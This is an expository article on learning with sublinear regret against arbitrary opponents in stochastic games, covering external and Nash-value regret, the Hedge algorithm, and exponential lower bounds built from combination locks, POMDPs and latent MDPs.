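# Sublinear regret against arbitrary opponents in stochastic games

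## Stochastic games, regret and independent learning

In a stochastic game, two or more players play over a series of states. At each step, every player sees the current state and picks an action, and their joint choice determines the rewards and the probability of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. Machine-learning researchers, many of whom call it a Markov game, use it as their standard model of several agents learning in a shared environment. With one player it reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of a single agent learning by trial and error, and with one state it reduces to a repeated matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors.

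A player in such a game controls only its own choices, and it may not know what the others want, how they learn or when they will change strategy. In games with one state, a simple algorithm still earns almost as much over many rounds as the best single action in hindsight, whatever the other players do. That guarantee fails once actions also move the players between states, and researchers have spent more than a decade studying how badly it fails and what can replace it.

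### The game and its value

The episodic version of the game splits play into K episodes of H steps each. There are S states at each step, A actions for the learner and B for the opponent. A learner that faces several others can treat them as one opponent with a joint action. The environment draws the first state of each episode at random. At step h both players see the state s, and the learner picks an action a while the opponent picks b. The learner then collects a reward r(h, s, a, b) between 0 and 1, and the game moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | h, s, a, b).

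A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy depends only on the current step and state, while a general policy may use the whole history of the episode. Each player commits to a policy before the episode starts, and an arbitrary opponent may change its policy in any way between episodes. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) also let the opponent know the game and the learner's algorithm, and choose its policy after seeing the learner's policy. The opponent's only limit is that it cannot foresee random draws.

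Write V(μ, ν) for the learner's expected total reward in an episode when it follows the policy μ and the opponent follows ν. This value lies between 0 and H. In a zero-sum game, where the opponent loses whatever the learner gains, one number summarises what careful play is worth, the minimax value:

v = max over μ of min over ν of V(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of V(μ, ν).

The learner has a Markov policy that earns at least v on average against every opponent, and the opponent has a Markov policy that keeps every learner's average at or below v. Backward induction computes v, starting from a value of zero after step H. At each earlier step h and state s, v(h, s) is the value of a matrix game whose entries are r(h, s, a, b) plus the expected value of the next state.

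A two-step coin game illustrates the recursion. At step 1 the learner and the opponent each pick heads or tails. If the picks match, they move to a good state, and otherwise to a dead one. In the good state they pick again, and the learner gets reward 1 for a match. The dead state always gives reward 0. The good state is therefore worth 1/2 and the dead state 0, so step 1 is a matching game in which a match is worth 1/2, and the minimax value is v = 1/4. The learner guarantees this value in expectation by tossing a fair coin at both steps. If the opponent always picks heads, however, a learner that always picks heads gets reward 1 in every episode, four times the minimax value.

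### Two kinds of regret

As the coin game suggests, the minimax value is a conservative benchmark. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) illustrates this with a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock for the first K/2 games and paper for the remaining K/2. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The equilibrium strategy, which picks each move with probability 1/3, averages zero against this or any other opponent. A player who always picks paper wins the first K/2 games and draws the rest, for a total score of K/2.

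External regret measures the shortfall against hindsight of this kind. Let μₖ and νₖ be the policies that the learner and the opponent play in episode k. Then

External regret = (max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, νₖ)) − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ),

where both sums run over the K episodes. The first term is what the best single policy would have earned against exactly the policies the opponent played. The second is what the learner earned, in expectation. Equilibrium play in the rock-paper-scissors example has external regret K/2. If regret grows more slowly than K, it is sublinear: the average loss per episode shrinks to zero, and the literature speaks of "no-regret" learning. The formula contains only the learner's rewards, so it makes sense in general-sum games too, where the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

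Regret compares the learner with one fixed policy because no algorithm can keep up with a player who has perfect foresight, who would pick paper and then scissors and win all K games. Blum and Mansour prove this in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. In each round, an adversary can give a loss of 0 to the action the algorithm is least likely to pick and a loss of 1 to every other action, which leaves the algorithm at least K(1 − 1/A) behind the best sequence of choices. The fixed-policy benchmark takes the opponent's policies as given, although a different learner might have provoked different ones. Policy regret is the variant that corrects for this.

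Regret also depends on which policies the maximum is taken over. Consider a game with two steps and a single state at each. At each step the player and the opponent both pick heads or tails, and the player earns 1 if the picks match. The opponent plays heads twice in half of the episodes and tails twice in the other half. Every Markov policy earns 1 per episode on average, since each pick is right half the time. A general policy can guess at step 1, infer the opponent's pick from its reward, and match for certain at step 2, so it earns 1.5 on average. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) want guarantees against general policies because the best reply to a changing sequence of Markov policies need not be Markov.

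Nash-value regret drops hindsight and uses the minimax value as the benchmark:

Nash-value regret = K·v − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ).

It is never larger than external regret. Let σ be a policy that earns the learner at least v against every opponent. Then V(σ, νₖ) ≥ v in each episode, so σ would have earned at least K·v in total, and the best policy in hindsight would have earned at least as much as σ. Subtracting the learner's own total from K·v and from the best policy's total gives the inequality. Because σ can be a Markov policy, the inequality still holds when the maximum is taken over Markov policies only.

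The gap between the two regrets is the best fixed policy's total minus K·v, which does not depend on the learner. It measures how much the opponent's play could be exploited. The gap is K/2 in the rock-paper-scissors example and zero if the opponent plays its own minimax policy throughout. A learner can therefore have no Nash-value regret and still gain nothing from an opponent's mistakes. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an intermediate measure, empirical Nash-value regret, by restricting the minimax opponent at each state to the policies it actually played.

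### The guarantee in a one-state game

When the game has one state and one step per episode, V(μ, ν) is the average payoff in a matrix game, and the Hedge algorithm keeps external regret small against every opponent. Hedge picks each action with probability proportional to exp(ηG), where G is the total reward the action would have earned so far and η is a small step size. Actions that would have done well become more likely, and every action keeps a positive probability.

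For rewards between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* bounds Hedge's regret by √(K ln A / 2), with η = √(8 ln A / K). With A = 2 and K = 10,000, this is about 59, or 0.006 per round. Against the opponent that switches from rock to paper, there are three actions, and the bound doubles because payoffs range from −1 to 1. Hedge's regret over 10,000 games is then at most about 148, so its total payoff is at least about 4,850, compared with 5,000 for constant paper.

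The proof follows a single quantity, the total weight W. It is easier to state in losses, where an action's loss is 1 minus its reward and its weight is exp(−η × total loss). At the start W = A. At the end W is at least the weight of the best action, exp(−ηL), where L is that action's total loss. In between, an inequality due to Hoeffding shows that in each round ln W drops by at least η times Hedge's expected loss, minus η²/8. If Hedge loses a lot, W must therefore fall a lot, but the best action puts a floor under it. Combining the two facts gives

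Hedge's total loss ≤ L + (ln A)/η + ηK/8,

and the stated choice of η balances the last two terms. The argument uses no assumption about where the losses come from. An opponent that studies Hedge's past play and tries to trip it up is as welcome as a coin.

No algorithm can do much better. Blum and Mansour let a fair coin decide in each round which of two actions gets a loss of 1. Every algorithm then has an expected loss of K/2, but by chance one of the two actions finishes ahead by an amount of order √K. Hedge requires the payoff that each unplayed action would have earned. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's move reveals all three payoffs. A player who sees only the payoff of the action it played must spend some rounds exploring. Sublinear regret is still possible, but the bound then grows with a power of the number of actions instead of its logarithm.

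### When every player keeps its regret low

Hedge requires no assumptions about the other players, so it suits an independent learner, an agent that updates its own policy from its own observations without coordinating with anyone. Foster and colleagues note that with independent learning, computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and a designer does not need to know how many other agents there will be or what their goals are. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, add that central coordination can be impractical or impossible when bandwidth is scarce, delays are long or data must stay private.

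Low regret also has a consequence for the players as a group. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a distribution over joint policies from which no player gains by committing in advance to a different policy. An example is a traffic light that lets one of two drivers through a crossing and stops the other, with each driver equally likely to go. A driver who committed to always going would crash half the time, and one who committed to always waiting would never get across. In an ε-approximate CCE, no player gains more than ε from such a commitment.

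If every player in a repeated game has external regret of at most εK after K rounds, then picking one of those rounds at random and playing its joint policy gives an ε-approximate CCE. A player's average gain from switching to any fixed policy is the total that policy would have earned over the K rounds minus the total the player did earn, divided by K. This is at most the player's regret divided by K, and so at most ε. Foster and colleagues note the converse, that if the average of the joint policies is an ε-approximate CCE, then every player's regret is at most εK.

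Players in a matrix game can therefore reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating if each runs Hedge. With two actions per player and rewards between 0 and 1, about 3,500 rounds suffice for ε = 0.01, however many players there are. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently of one another, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one, even in two-player matrix games.

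The argument requires low regret only against the players in the game. In self-play, one designer chooses the algorithm that all the players run, so each learner needs low regret only against others running that algorithm. Theorists therefore study regret in self-play separately from regret against arbitrary opponents.

### A stochastic game as one very large matrix game

All of this theory can be applied to a stochastic game, but with a drawback. The stochastic game becomes a matrix game whose rows are the learner's policies μ, whose columns are the opponent's policies ν, and whose entries are the values V(μ, ν). Each episode is one round of this matrix game.

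Suppose a game has S = 5 states at each step, H = 10 steps per episode and A = 2 actions for the learner. A deterministic Markov policy picks one of two actions at each of the 50 step-state pairs, so there are 2^50 such policies, about 1.1 quadrillion. Allowing randomised Markov policies does not raise the hindsight maximum. An episode visits each pair at most once, so the total expected reward is linear in the action probabilities at any one pair when the others are held fixed, and some deterministic policy therefore attains the maximum.

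Hedge's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows, so the roughly one quadrillion rows here contribute a factor of ln 2^50, about 34.7, under the square root. Rewards per episode now run from 0 to 10, which multiplies the bound by 10. Over 10,000 episodes the regret is at most about 4,160 out of a possible total of 100,000, or 0.42 per episode, against the best of all 2^50 policies. The general formula, H√(K·S·H·ln A / 2), grows at most polynomially in every quantity. This result covers only Markov policies. A general policy in the same game can make a separate choice for each of about 5.6 billion histories of states and own actions, and the bound then exceeds the largest possible total reward until K reaches roughly 1.9 billion.

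Even for Markov policies, the learner cannot run the algorithm as described, because Hedge must know after each episode what all 2^50 policies would have earned. In rock-paper-scissors, seeing the opponent's move is enough to work this out, but in the coin game, a learner that fails to match at step 1 moves to the dead state and doesn't see what the opponent would have picked in the good one. A crude remedy is to treat each policy as a separate action whose payoff the learner sees only by playing it. Blum and Mansour's conversion of Hedge-type algorithms to that kind of feedback gives a regret of order K^(2/3)·N^(1/3)·log N for N actions, provided K is at least N. Here N is 2^50, so the guarantee applies only after about a quadrillion episodes. This remedy ignores some of the information in each episode, since many policies would have taken the same path. If no learner can exploit that overlap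 against an arbitrary opponent, the problem is statistically hard, meaning that it takes too many episodes regardless of computing power.

Even if a referee told the learner after every episode what each policy would have earned, Hedge would have to store 2^50 weights, about 9 petabytes at 8 bytes each, and update every one before the next episode. This difficulty is called computational hardness, meaning that the learner has enough information but no known fast way to use it. Having many options does not by itself prove that no fast way exists. Blum and Mansour give the example of choosing a driving route each day, where the number of routes can be exponential in the size of the road network, yet algorithms achieve low regret in polynomial time.

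### Why the environment changes between episodes

On the road network, traffic changes the travel time on each road, but a left turn at a given intersection always leads to the same street. Liu, Wang and Jin cite a similar result for MDPs: several algorithms achieve sublinear regret against the best Markov policy if an adversary can change the rewards but not the transitions. In a stochastic game, the opponent's actions can affect both.

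Yorulmaz and colleagues make this precise with the idea of an induced MDP. Fix the opponent's Markov policy νₖ in episode k and average over its actions. The learner then faces an ordinary one-player problem with

rₖ(h, s, a) = Σ_b νₖ(b | h, s) · r(h, s, a, b) and Pₖ(s′ | h, s, a) = Σ_b νₖ(b | h, s) · P(s′ | h, s, a, b).

If νₖ is the same in every episode, so is the induced MDP, and single-agent methods suffice, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes. If νₖ changes, so do the rewards and the transitions. Suppose the opponent in the coin game picks heads at step 1 with probability 0.9 in one episode and 0.2 in the next. The learner's probability of reaching the good state by picking heads then drops from 0.9 to 0.2, although the rules of the game have not changed.

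Other learners cause such shifts by learning. Each updates its policy after an episode, which changes the induced MDP of every other player, even one whose own policy has stayed the same. Convergence proofs that assume a stable environment therefore no longer apply. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners that ignore the problem may fail to converge, though they often perform acceptably in practice. The learner also contributes to these shifts, because its actions affect the rewards from which the others learn, and therefore the policies they choose next and the MDP it faces in the following episode.

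## An opponent whose actions are hidden

The harm an arbitrary opponent can do by exploiting these shifts depends on what the learner sees. In the hidden-action setting, which many papers call an "unknown" or "uninformed" game, the learner sees the state, its own action and its reward, but never the opponent's action. If the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome, the learner cannot tell whether the cause is chance or a change in the opponent's policy.

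Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that external regret can then be exponentially large in the length of the episode. For every H ≥ 2 and every K, they construct a zero-sum stochastic game with at most 2 states per step, 2 actions for the learner and 4 for the opponent. In this game every algorithm has a worst-case external regret of at least a constant times

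min{√(2^H · K), K}.

Regret therefore stays linear until K reaches the order of 2^H, regardless of computing power. The game is small, with at most 80 step-state pairs when it has 40 steps.

### A lock whose labels change

The proof begins with a single player and adapts the combination lock, a standard example in reinforcement learning where the only reward comes after one exact sequence of actions. The version below is simpler than the one in the proof because its rewards have no noise and every episode starts on the right track.

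Each of the H steps has two states, labeled 0 and 1, one right and one wrong. The learner sees a state's label but not whether the state is right. Two strings of H bits control the lock. The secret string X = x₁x₂…x_H stays the same in all K episodes. The string Y = y₁y₂…y_H lists the label of the right state at each step, and fresh coin tosses determine it in every episode.

An episode starts in the right state of step 1. The right action at step h is the secret bit x_h XOR (written ⊕) the label of the current state, so the learner should copy the label if x_h is 0 and play the opposite if x_h is 1. In a right state, the right action leads to the next right state and the other action leads to the next wrong state. In a wrong state, both actions lead to the next wrong state, so after one mistake the learner stays in wrong states for the rest of the episode. The learner gets reward 1 for playing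 the right action in the right state at step H, and every other reward is 0.

When H = 3, X = 110 and Y = 010, the secret instructions are "opposite, opposite, copy". The table shows two learners in this episode. The first makes no mistakes. The second copies the label at step 1 instead of playing the opposite, then follows the instructions correctly.

| Step | Secret bit | Label of the right state | No mistake: label seen | No mistake: action | Early mistake: label seen | Early mistake: action |
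|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | | | 1 | | 0 |

The first learner sees the labels 0, 1, 0 and the second sees 0, 0, 1, and neither sequence is stronger evidence of a mistake than the other. On the right track, the labels at steps 2 and 3 are y₂ and y₃, which are two fair coin tosses. Off the track, they are the opposites of y₂ and y₃, which are also fair coin tosses. All four possible pairs of labels at these steps therefore have probability 1/4 whatever the learner does. A learner that sees 0, 0, 1 may still be on the right track (if Y = 001), or it may have gone wrong at step 1 (if Y = 010) or at step 2 (if Y = 000).

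The lock is hard to learn because its labels change between episodes. If Y were the same in every episode, there would be only 4H combinations of step, state and action, each with one fixed outcome, and a learner could map them all in at most 4H episodes, which is 160 for H = 40. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different way to make a lock intractable, in which each state produces observations from an exponentially large set, so the learner almost always sees something new and cannot recognise which state it is in. The lock of Tian and colleagues needs only two labels because their meaning changes every episode.

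### From the lock to 2^H slot machines

Let L be the string of labels the learner saw in an episode and A the string of actions it played. The learner wins exactly when A = X ⊕ L, bit by bit, which is the same as A ⊕ L = X, so each episode tests A ⊕ L as a candidate for the secret string. The second learner in the table played A = 011 and saw L = 001, so it tested 010 and can now rule it out, leaving seven candidates. That candidate was wrong in only one bit, but the learner can't tell, because every wrong candidate earns 0.

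Learning the lock is thus a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it picked. The lock has 2^H arms, one for each candidate string, and only one is good.

The proof makes this exact by turning any algorithm for the lock into a bandit player. The player tosses coins to generate a string of labels L, shows them to the algorithm one at a time, and records the algorithm's actions A. It then pulls arm A ⊕ L and gives the algorithm the payoff as the reward for the episode. This simulation has the same distribution as the real lock, where the labels are also coin tosses that do not depend on the algorithm's actions. The algorithm's regret on the lock therefore equals the player's regret on the bandit, so known lower bounds for bandits also apply to the lock.

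For H = 20 there are 1,048,576 arms, and for H = 40 there are about 1.1 × 10^12. A learner that never repeats a failed arm needs, on average, about half as many episodes as there are arms to get its first reward. At a thousand episodes per second, trying every arm for H = 40 would take about 35 years. If X is also chosen by coin tosses, a learner that plays a million episodes with H = 40 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning even once, so its regret is practically the full million.

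When rewards are deterministic, the learner stops losing once it has found X, and its regret never exceeds 2^H. Tian and colleagues get the larger bound √(2^H · K) by adding noise. In their version, a coin toss decides whether the episode starts in the right state or the wrong one. Ending in the right state gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and ending in the wrong state gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 − ε. The right string therefore earns reward 1 with overall probability 1/2, and every other string does so with probability 1/2 − ε.

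Telling a good arm from a bad one now takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls, so checking all the arms takes on the order of 2^H/ε² episodes. The proof sets ε to the smaller of √(2^H/K) and 1/4, so the gap is just too small to detect reliably in K episodes. A learner that cannot find the good arm loses about ε per episode, or about εK = √(2^H · K) in total. When K is below 16 · 2^H, ε is 1/4 and the loss is proportional to K. For H = 20 and K = 10^10, the formula gives a loss of about 10^8, or 0.01 per episode, ignoring the constant factor.

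### How the opponent operates the lock

The result so far is a lemma about a one-player decision process in which an adversary picks new transitions for every episode. A stochastic game has fixed rules, so the opponent must produce these changes through its actions, and four actions are enough. If the current state has label i, the next label is as follows.

| Opponent's action | Learner plays 0 | Learner plays 1 |
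|---|---|---|
| 1 | i | i |
| 2 | 1 − i | 1 − i |
| 3 | i | 1 − i |
| 4 | 1 − i | i |

The opponent knows X and tosses coins to choose a new Y before each episode. In a wrong state it plays action 1 or 2, whichever leads to the next wrong label. In a right state it plays action 3 or 4, whichever sends the right action to the next right label and the other action to the wrong one.

In the example above, the opponent plays 3 at step 1, so action 1 leads to the right state with label 1 and action 0 leads to the wrong state with label 0. If the learner makes the mistake, the opponent plays 2 at step 2, and both of the learner's actions lead to the wrong state with label 1. At the last step, the opponent's action must also determine the reward, because the winning state changes with Y.

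In each episode the opponent plays a Markov policy that depends only on the step and the label, and it never reacts to anything the learner has done. X and Y exist only in the opponent's policy, not in the rules of the game, so a learner that knew every transition probability and reward in advance would still have to search through 2^H candidates.

The same fixed Markov policy is the best reply in every episode, so a changing best reply also does not explain the learner's failure. In the simplified lock, "opposite, opposite, copy" wins every episode, whatever Y is. In the noisy version it does not win every episode, but it is still the best reply in each one. The opponent changes its policy K times, but external regret compares the learner with this single rule of H bits. For H = 40 the learner needs to find only 40 bits, but each failed episode rules out only one of the 2^40 possibilities.

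### Would the lock be hard if the learner saw the actions?

This particular lock would be easy to solve if the learner could see the opponent's actions. The opponent plays 3 or 4 in right states and 1 or 2 in wrong ones, so its actions expose each mistake one step later. If the learner copies the label at step 1 and then sees the opponent play 2, it knows that it is in a wrong state and that the first instruction must be "opposite". It can correct this bit in the next episode. Every losing episode reveals at least one new bit, so the learner loses at most H times. For H = 40, that is at most 40 losing episodes instead of about a trillion.

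The opponent cannot disguise the difference by also playing 3 or 4 in wrong states, because under these rules one of the learner's two actions would then lead back to the right state, and an early mistake would no longer ruin the episode. This construction depends on hiding the opponent's actions. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used other constructions to prove exponential lower bounds for learners that see every action of the opponent.

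Seeing all the transitions helps more. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies one-player processes with adversarial transitions under several kinds of feedback. If the learner sees the complete transition function after each episode, its regret against the best Markov policy is at most of order √(H³S²AK log A), with no exponential factor, even if it sees only the rewards it collected. In the lock, a complete list of transitions would reveal almost the whole secret string after one episode, because the right states are the ones where the two actions lead to different places.

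### Learners with memory, and how tight the bound is

The lower bound also covers general policies, which can remember earlier labels and actions. The simulation with the slot machines works for any algorithm, including one that remembers everything it has seen. In the lock, a general policy cannot detect its mistakes from its memory of the current episode, which holds only the learner's own actions and a series of coin tosses that carry no information about whether those actions were correct.

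The exponential rate is also close to the best possible. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that, when the learner sees only its own trajectory, the optimal regret against the best Markov policy is of order √(A^H · S · K), up to logarithmic factors and powers of H. For the lower bound, they generalise the lock to A actions, which gives A^H arms, and use S/2 separate copies. Each copy gets 2K/S episodes, and summing the regret over the copies produces the factor S under the square root.

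Their upper bound also improves on treating every policy as a separate arm, which needs about a quadrillion episodes when H = 10, S = 5 and A = 2. An episode of that game has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible action sequences. After each episode, the algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues updates its estimate for every policy that would have played the same actions in the states it visited. The bound in their proof, √(2H³ · S · A^H · K · ln A), falls below the largest possible regret after about 71,000 episodes. Using the overlap between policies therefore removes S from the exponent but leaves H there. Like Hedge, the algorithm still keeps a weight for every policy, so it is not practical.

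The rate is worse if the benchmark may also use memory. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measure regret against the best general policy when an adversary fixes all the transitions in advance. They prove matching upper and lower bounds of order √((SA)^H · K), up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each of the about (SA)^H possible trajectories. To update an estimate, it divides the trajectory's total loss by roughly the probability that its own policy would choose those actions. It does not need to estimate the transitions, which helps because averaging transitions that change can be misleading.

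For H = 10, S = 5 and A = 2, the factor (SA)^H is 10^10, compared with 5,120 for A^H · S. Under the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, regret stays linear, up to logarithmic factors, until K reaches roughly a trillion. Tian and colleagues proved that regret can be exponential even against a Markov benchmark, which is the easier of the two targets for the learner.

### Where the lower bound does not apply

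The lower bound does not carry over to self-play. The opponent in the lock follows a script based on a secret string that the learner does not know, and a designer who chooses one algorithm for both players has no reason to include such a script. Tian and colleagues point out that the lower bound does not contradict existing results on minimising external regret in self-play, which researchers do as a step towards finding equilibria.

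Requiring the opponent to have low regret too would not be enough, however. In the simplified lock, the learner earns 0 in every episode while it is still searching for X. That is the lowest possible reward, so an opponent that wants to minimise the learner's reward has no regret during the search. Self-play is a stronger restriction because it rules out policies that the algorithm both players run would never produce.

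The lock also cannot cause positive Nash-value regret. Its opponent always leaves the learner one way to win, but it could choose a last action that gives a reward of 0 whatever the learner does, so the minimax value of the simplified game is 0. Every learner earns at least 0, so none has positive Nash-value regret, even if its external regret is close to K. Tian and colleagues use their theorem to justify this weaker benchmark. Their algorithm, V-OL, has sublinear Nash-value regret against every opponent, even when the opponent's actions are hidden.

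## An opponent whose actions are seen but whose policy is not

A learner that sees the opponent's actions can easily solve the lock of Tian and colleagues, but Liu, Wang and Jin proved in 2022 that seeing the actions is not enough in general. They give three constructions in which, however the learner uses what it sees, its regret grows in proportion to K until K reaches the order of 2^H.

Seeing an opponent's actions reveals much less than seeing its policy, because a policy specifies what the opponent would do in every situation, while the actions show only what it did in the situations that arose. In all three constructions the learner may know every rule of the game in advance, so it only has to learn how the opponent plays.

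### A fixed opponent with a memory

Single-agent methods achieve sublinear regret against an opponent that follows one Markov policy in every episode. Liu, Wang and Jin consider an opponent that also follows the same policy in every episode, but a general one, so its actions may depend on everything that has happened in the episode. They construct a game with a constant number of states and actions in which regret against the best Markov policy is at least a constant times min{K, 2^H}.

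The proof uses a hard problem from single-agent learning, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step of a POMDP, the agent's action changes a hidden state, and the agent sees only an observation, which determines the reward and whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. For example, a robot that cannot see behind a cupboard has to infer from earlier observations what might be there, so its best action can depend on the whole history.

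Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) prove in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* that some very small POMDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn. Liu, Wang and Jin use one of these, another combination lock, with two hidden states, four actions and a secret code of actions. The agent starts in the right state, and one mistake moves it to the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Both states produce the same observation until the last step, when the right state gives reward 1 and the wrong state gives 0. With n steps there are 4^(n−1) possible codes, because the action at the last step has no effect.

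To turn a POMDP into a game, Liu, Wang and Jin split each of its steps in two. At odd steps only the learner's action matters. If the state is the observation o and the learner plays a, the next state is the pair (o, a). At even steps only the opponent's action matters. The opponent picks an observation, which becomes the next state. Since the opponent remembers the whole episode, it can compute the POMDP's probability of each observation given this history and draw one from that distribution. The learner's experience is then the same as in the POMDP. If the POMDP has O observations and A actions, the game has OA + O states, A actions for the learner and O for the opponent, and twice as many steps.

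Suppose the POMDP has four steps, the observations are "dark" and "lit", and the secret sequence is 3, 1, 4. The game then has 2 · 4 + 2 = 10 states and eight steps. The table shows what happens when the learner plays 3, 2, 4. Nothing of interest happens after step 6.

| Game step | State | Player whose action matters | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | learner | 3 | (dark, 3) |
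| 2 | (dark, 3) | opponent | dark | dark |
| 3 | dark | learner | 2 | (dark, 2) |
| 4 | (dark, 2) | opponent | dark | dark |
| 5 | dark | learner | 4 | (dark, 4) |
| 6 | (dark, 4) | opponent | dark | dark, no reward |

If the learner had played 3, 1, 4 instead of 3, 2, 4, the opponent would have answered "lit" at step 6, for a reward of 1. The state at step 6 is (dark, 4) in both cases, so a Markov opponent could not respond differently, but this opponent can because it remembers what the learner played at step 3. The learner sees the opponent play "dark" three times, but each of these actions only reveals the next state, which the learner would see anyway. After the episode, the learner knows that 3, 2, 4 is not the code, which leaves 63 candidates.

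An H-step game built this way has 2^(H−2) candidate codes. As in the lock of Tian and colleagues, each failed episode rules out only one. If all codes are equally likely, the learner's expected regret is therefore at least (K − 1)/2 for every K up to 2^(H−2).

Here too, one Markov policy is the best reply in every episode. It plays action 3 at step 1, action 1 at step 3 and action 4 at step 5, regardless of the state.

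The code is hard to find because the right and wrong hidden states produce the same observations until the end. Memory alone does not make an opponent this hard to learn. Jin and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes when the observations carry enough information about the hidden state, which roughly means that two different mixtures of hidden states never produce the same, or almost the same, distribution of observations. This algorithm would work against an opponent that simulates such a POMDP.

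### An opponent that draws one of H simple policies

Liu, Wang and Jin next consider an opponent without memory. Before each episode, it picks one of only H Markov policies uniformly at random. The learner does not know this set of policies and sees only the opponent's actions. Regret against the best Markov policy is still at least a constant times min{K, 2^H}/H, in a game with O(H) states and O(H) actions.

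This construction simulates a latent MDP, a collection of M ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. At the start of each episode, one of them is chosen at random and applies until the episode ends, but the agent is not told which. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) mentions medical treatment and web applications as uses. For instance, a patient may have a type that stays the same throughout a course of treatment but is unknown to the doctor.

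Kwon and colleagues build a latent MDP in which the agent learns nothing from a wrong sequence of actions except that it is wrong. Here is their construction with M = 3 sets of rules, four actions and the secret sequence 3, 1, 4. The agent starts "in", and once it is "out" it stays out and earns nothing.

| Rules in force | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 3 stays in, other actions go out | 1 stays in, other actions go out | 4 earns reward 1 |
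| Set 2 | every action stays in | 1 goes out, other actions stay in | no reward |
| Set 3 | 3 goes out, other actions stay in | 1 stays in, other actions go out | no reward |

Whatever the agent plays at step 1, exactly one of the three sets sends it out, and whatever it plays at step 2, exactly one of the remaining two does. So for all 64 sequences, the agent goes out at step 1, goes out at step 2 or reaches step 3, each with probability 1/3. An agent that plays 3 and goes out may have made a mistake under set 1 or played the right action under set 3. The agent can identify the right sequence only from the reward, which it gets only when set 1 is in force.

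The sets of rules that never give a reward make it harder for the agent to tell which actions are wrong. If set 1 were always in force, going out would immediately reveal a wrong action, and the agent could find the sequence one action at a time.

The simulation again uses two steps of the game for each step of the latent MDP. If the state is "in" and the learner plays 3, the first step moves the game to state (in, 3). In the second step, the opponent chooses the next state and the reward. It plays "in, reward 0" if it has drawn the policy for set 1 or set 2, and "out, reward 0" if it has drawn the policy for set 3. This choice depends only on the step, the current state and the policy drawn before the episode, so the opponent doesn't need to remember the learner's earlier actions. The learner sees the opponent's action, but the action contains only the next state and reward, which the learner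 sees anyway. In general, a latent MDP with S states, A actions and rewards of 0 or 1 becomes a game with SA + S states, in which the opponent has 2S actions and one Markov policy per set of rules.

For a game of 40 steps, this gives 20 sets of rules and 4^20 sequences, about 1.1 trillion. The right sequence earns a reward only when set 1 is in force, so it averages 0.05 per episode. This is the source of the factor 1/H in the bound. Playing that sequence for a million episodes would earn about 50,000, while a learner that has to search for it would almost certainly earn nothing.

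An opponent with memory could produce the same behavior from a single fixed policy. After the learner has played 3 at the first step and stayed in, sets 1 and 2 are equally likely, so the opponent could respond to a 1 at the next step by sending the learner out with probability 1/2, without having chosen a set. In this sense, a random draw from a few simple policies can substitute for memory.

The number of policies, M, matters more than the length of the game, H. Kwon and colleagues prove that coming within ε of the best policy can take on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes, and they stress that this lower bound is not exponential in H when M is fixed. For latent MDPs with deterministic transitions, they give an algorithm that needs on the order of H · (SA)^M episodes, up to a factor polynomial in M. When transitions are deterministic, the number of episodes needed against an opponent that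 switches between two policies is therefore not exponential in H.

### A benchmark with a memory

In both constructions so far, the learner competes with the best Markov policy. The third construction of Liu, Wang and Jin uses the best general policy as the benchmark, and it is exponentially hard even if the opponent reveals its policy after every episode.

The game has a single state, and both players pick 0 or 1 at each step. The only reward comes at the last step, when the learner gets 1 for matching the opponent's action. Before each episode, the opponent tosses a fair coin for every step, then plays the results in order. Each sequence of results is a deterministic Markov policy, and there are 2^H of them.

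When H = 21 and K = 1,000, every learner expects to earn 500, because the opponent's last action in each episode is a coin toss independent of everything the learner has seen. Revealing the list after the episode doesn't help, since the opponent makes a new one for the next episode. In this game it also adds no information, because the learner has already watched the opponent play the whole list.

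The best general policy in hindsight earns almost twice as much as the learner. The opponent's first 20 actions, which we call the opening, can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 different sequences, and 1,000 episodes use at most 1,000 of them. A policy can contain a lookup table that gives, for each opening that occurred, the action with which the opponent ended that episode. The table fails only if two episodes share an opening but end differently. The 1,000 episodes form 499,500 pairs, so on average about 0.48 pairs share an opening, and half of those end differently. The best table earns about 999.8 on average, so the learner's regret is almost 500.

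Liu, Wang and Jin show that the regret is at least K/4 as long as K is below 2^(H−2), which is 524,288 in this example. For such K, at least half of the episodes on average have an opening that no other episode shares. The table wins all of these and at least half of the rest, so it wins at least 3K/4 episodes on average, compared with K/2 for the learner.

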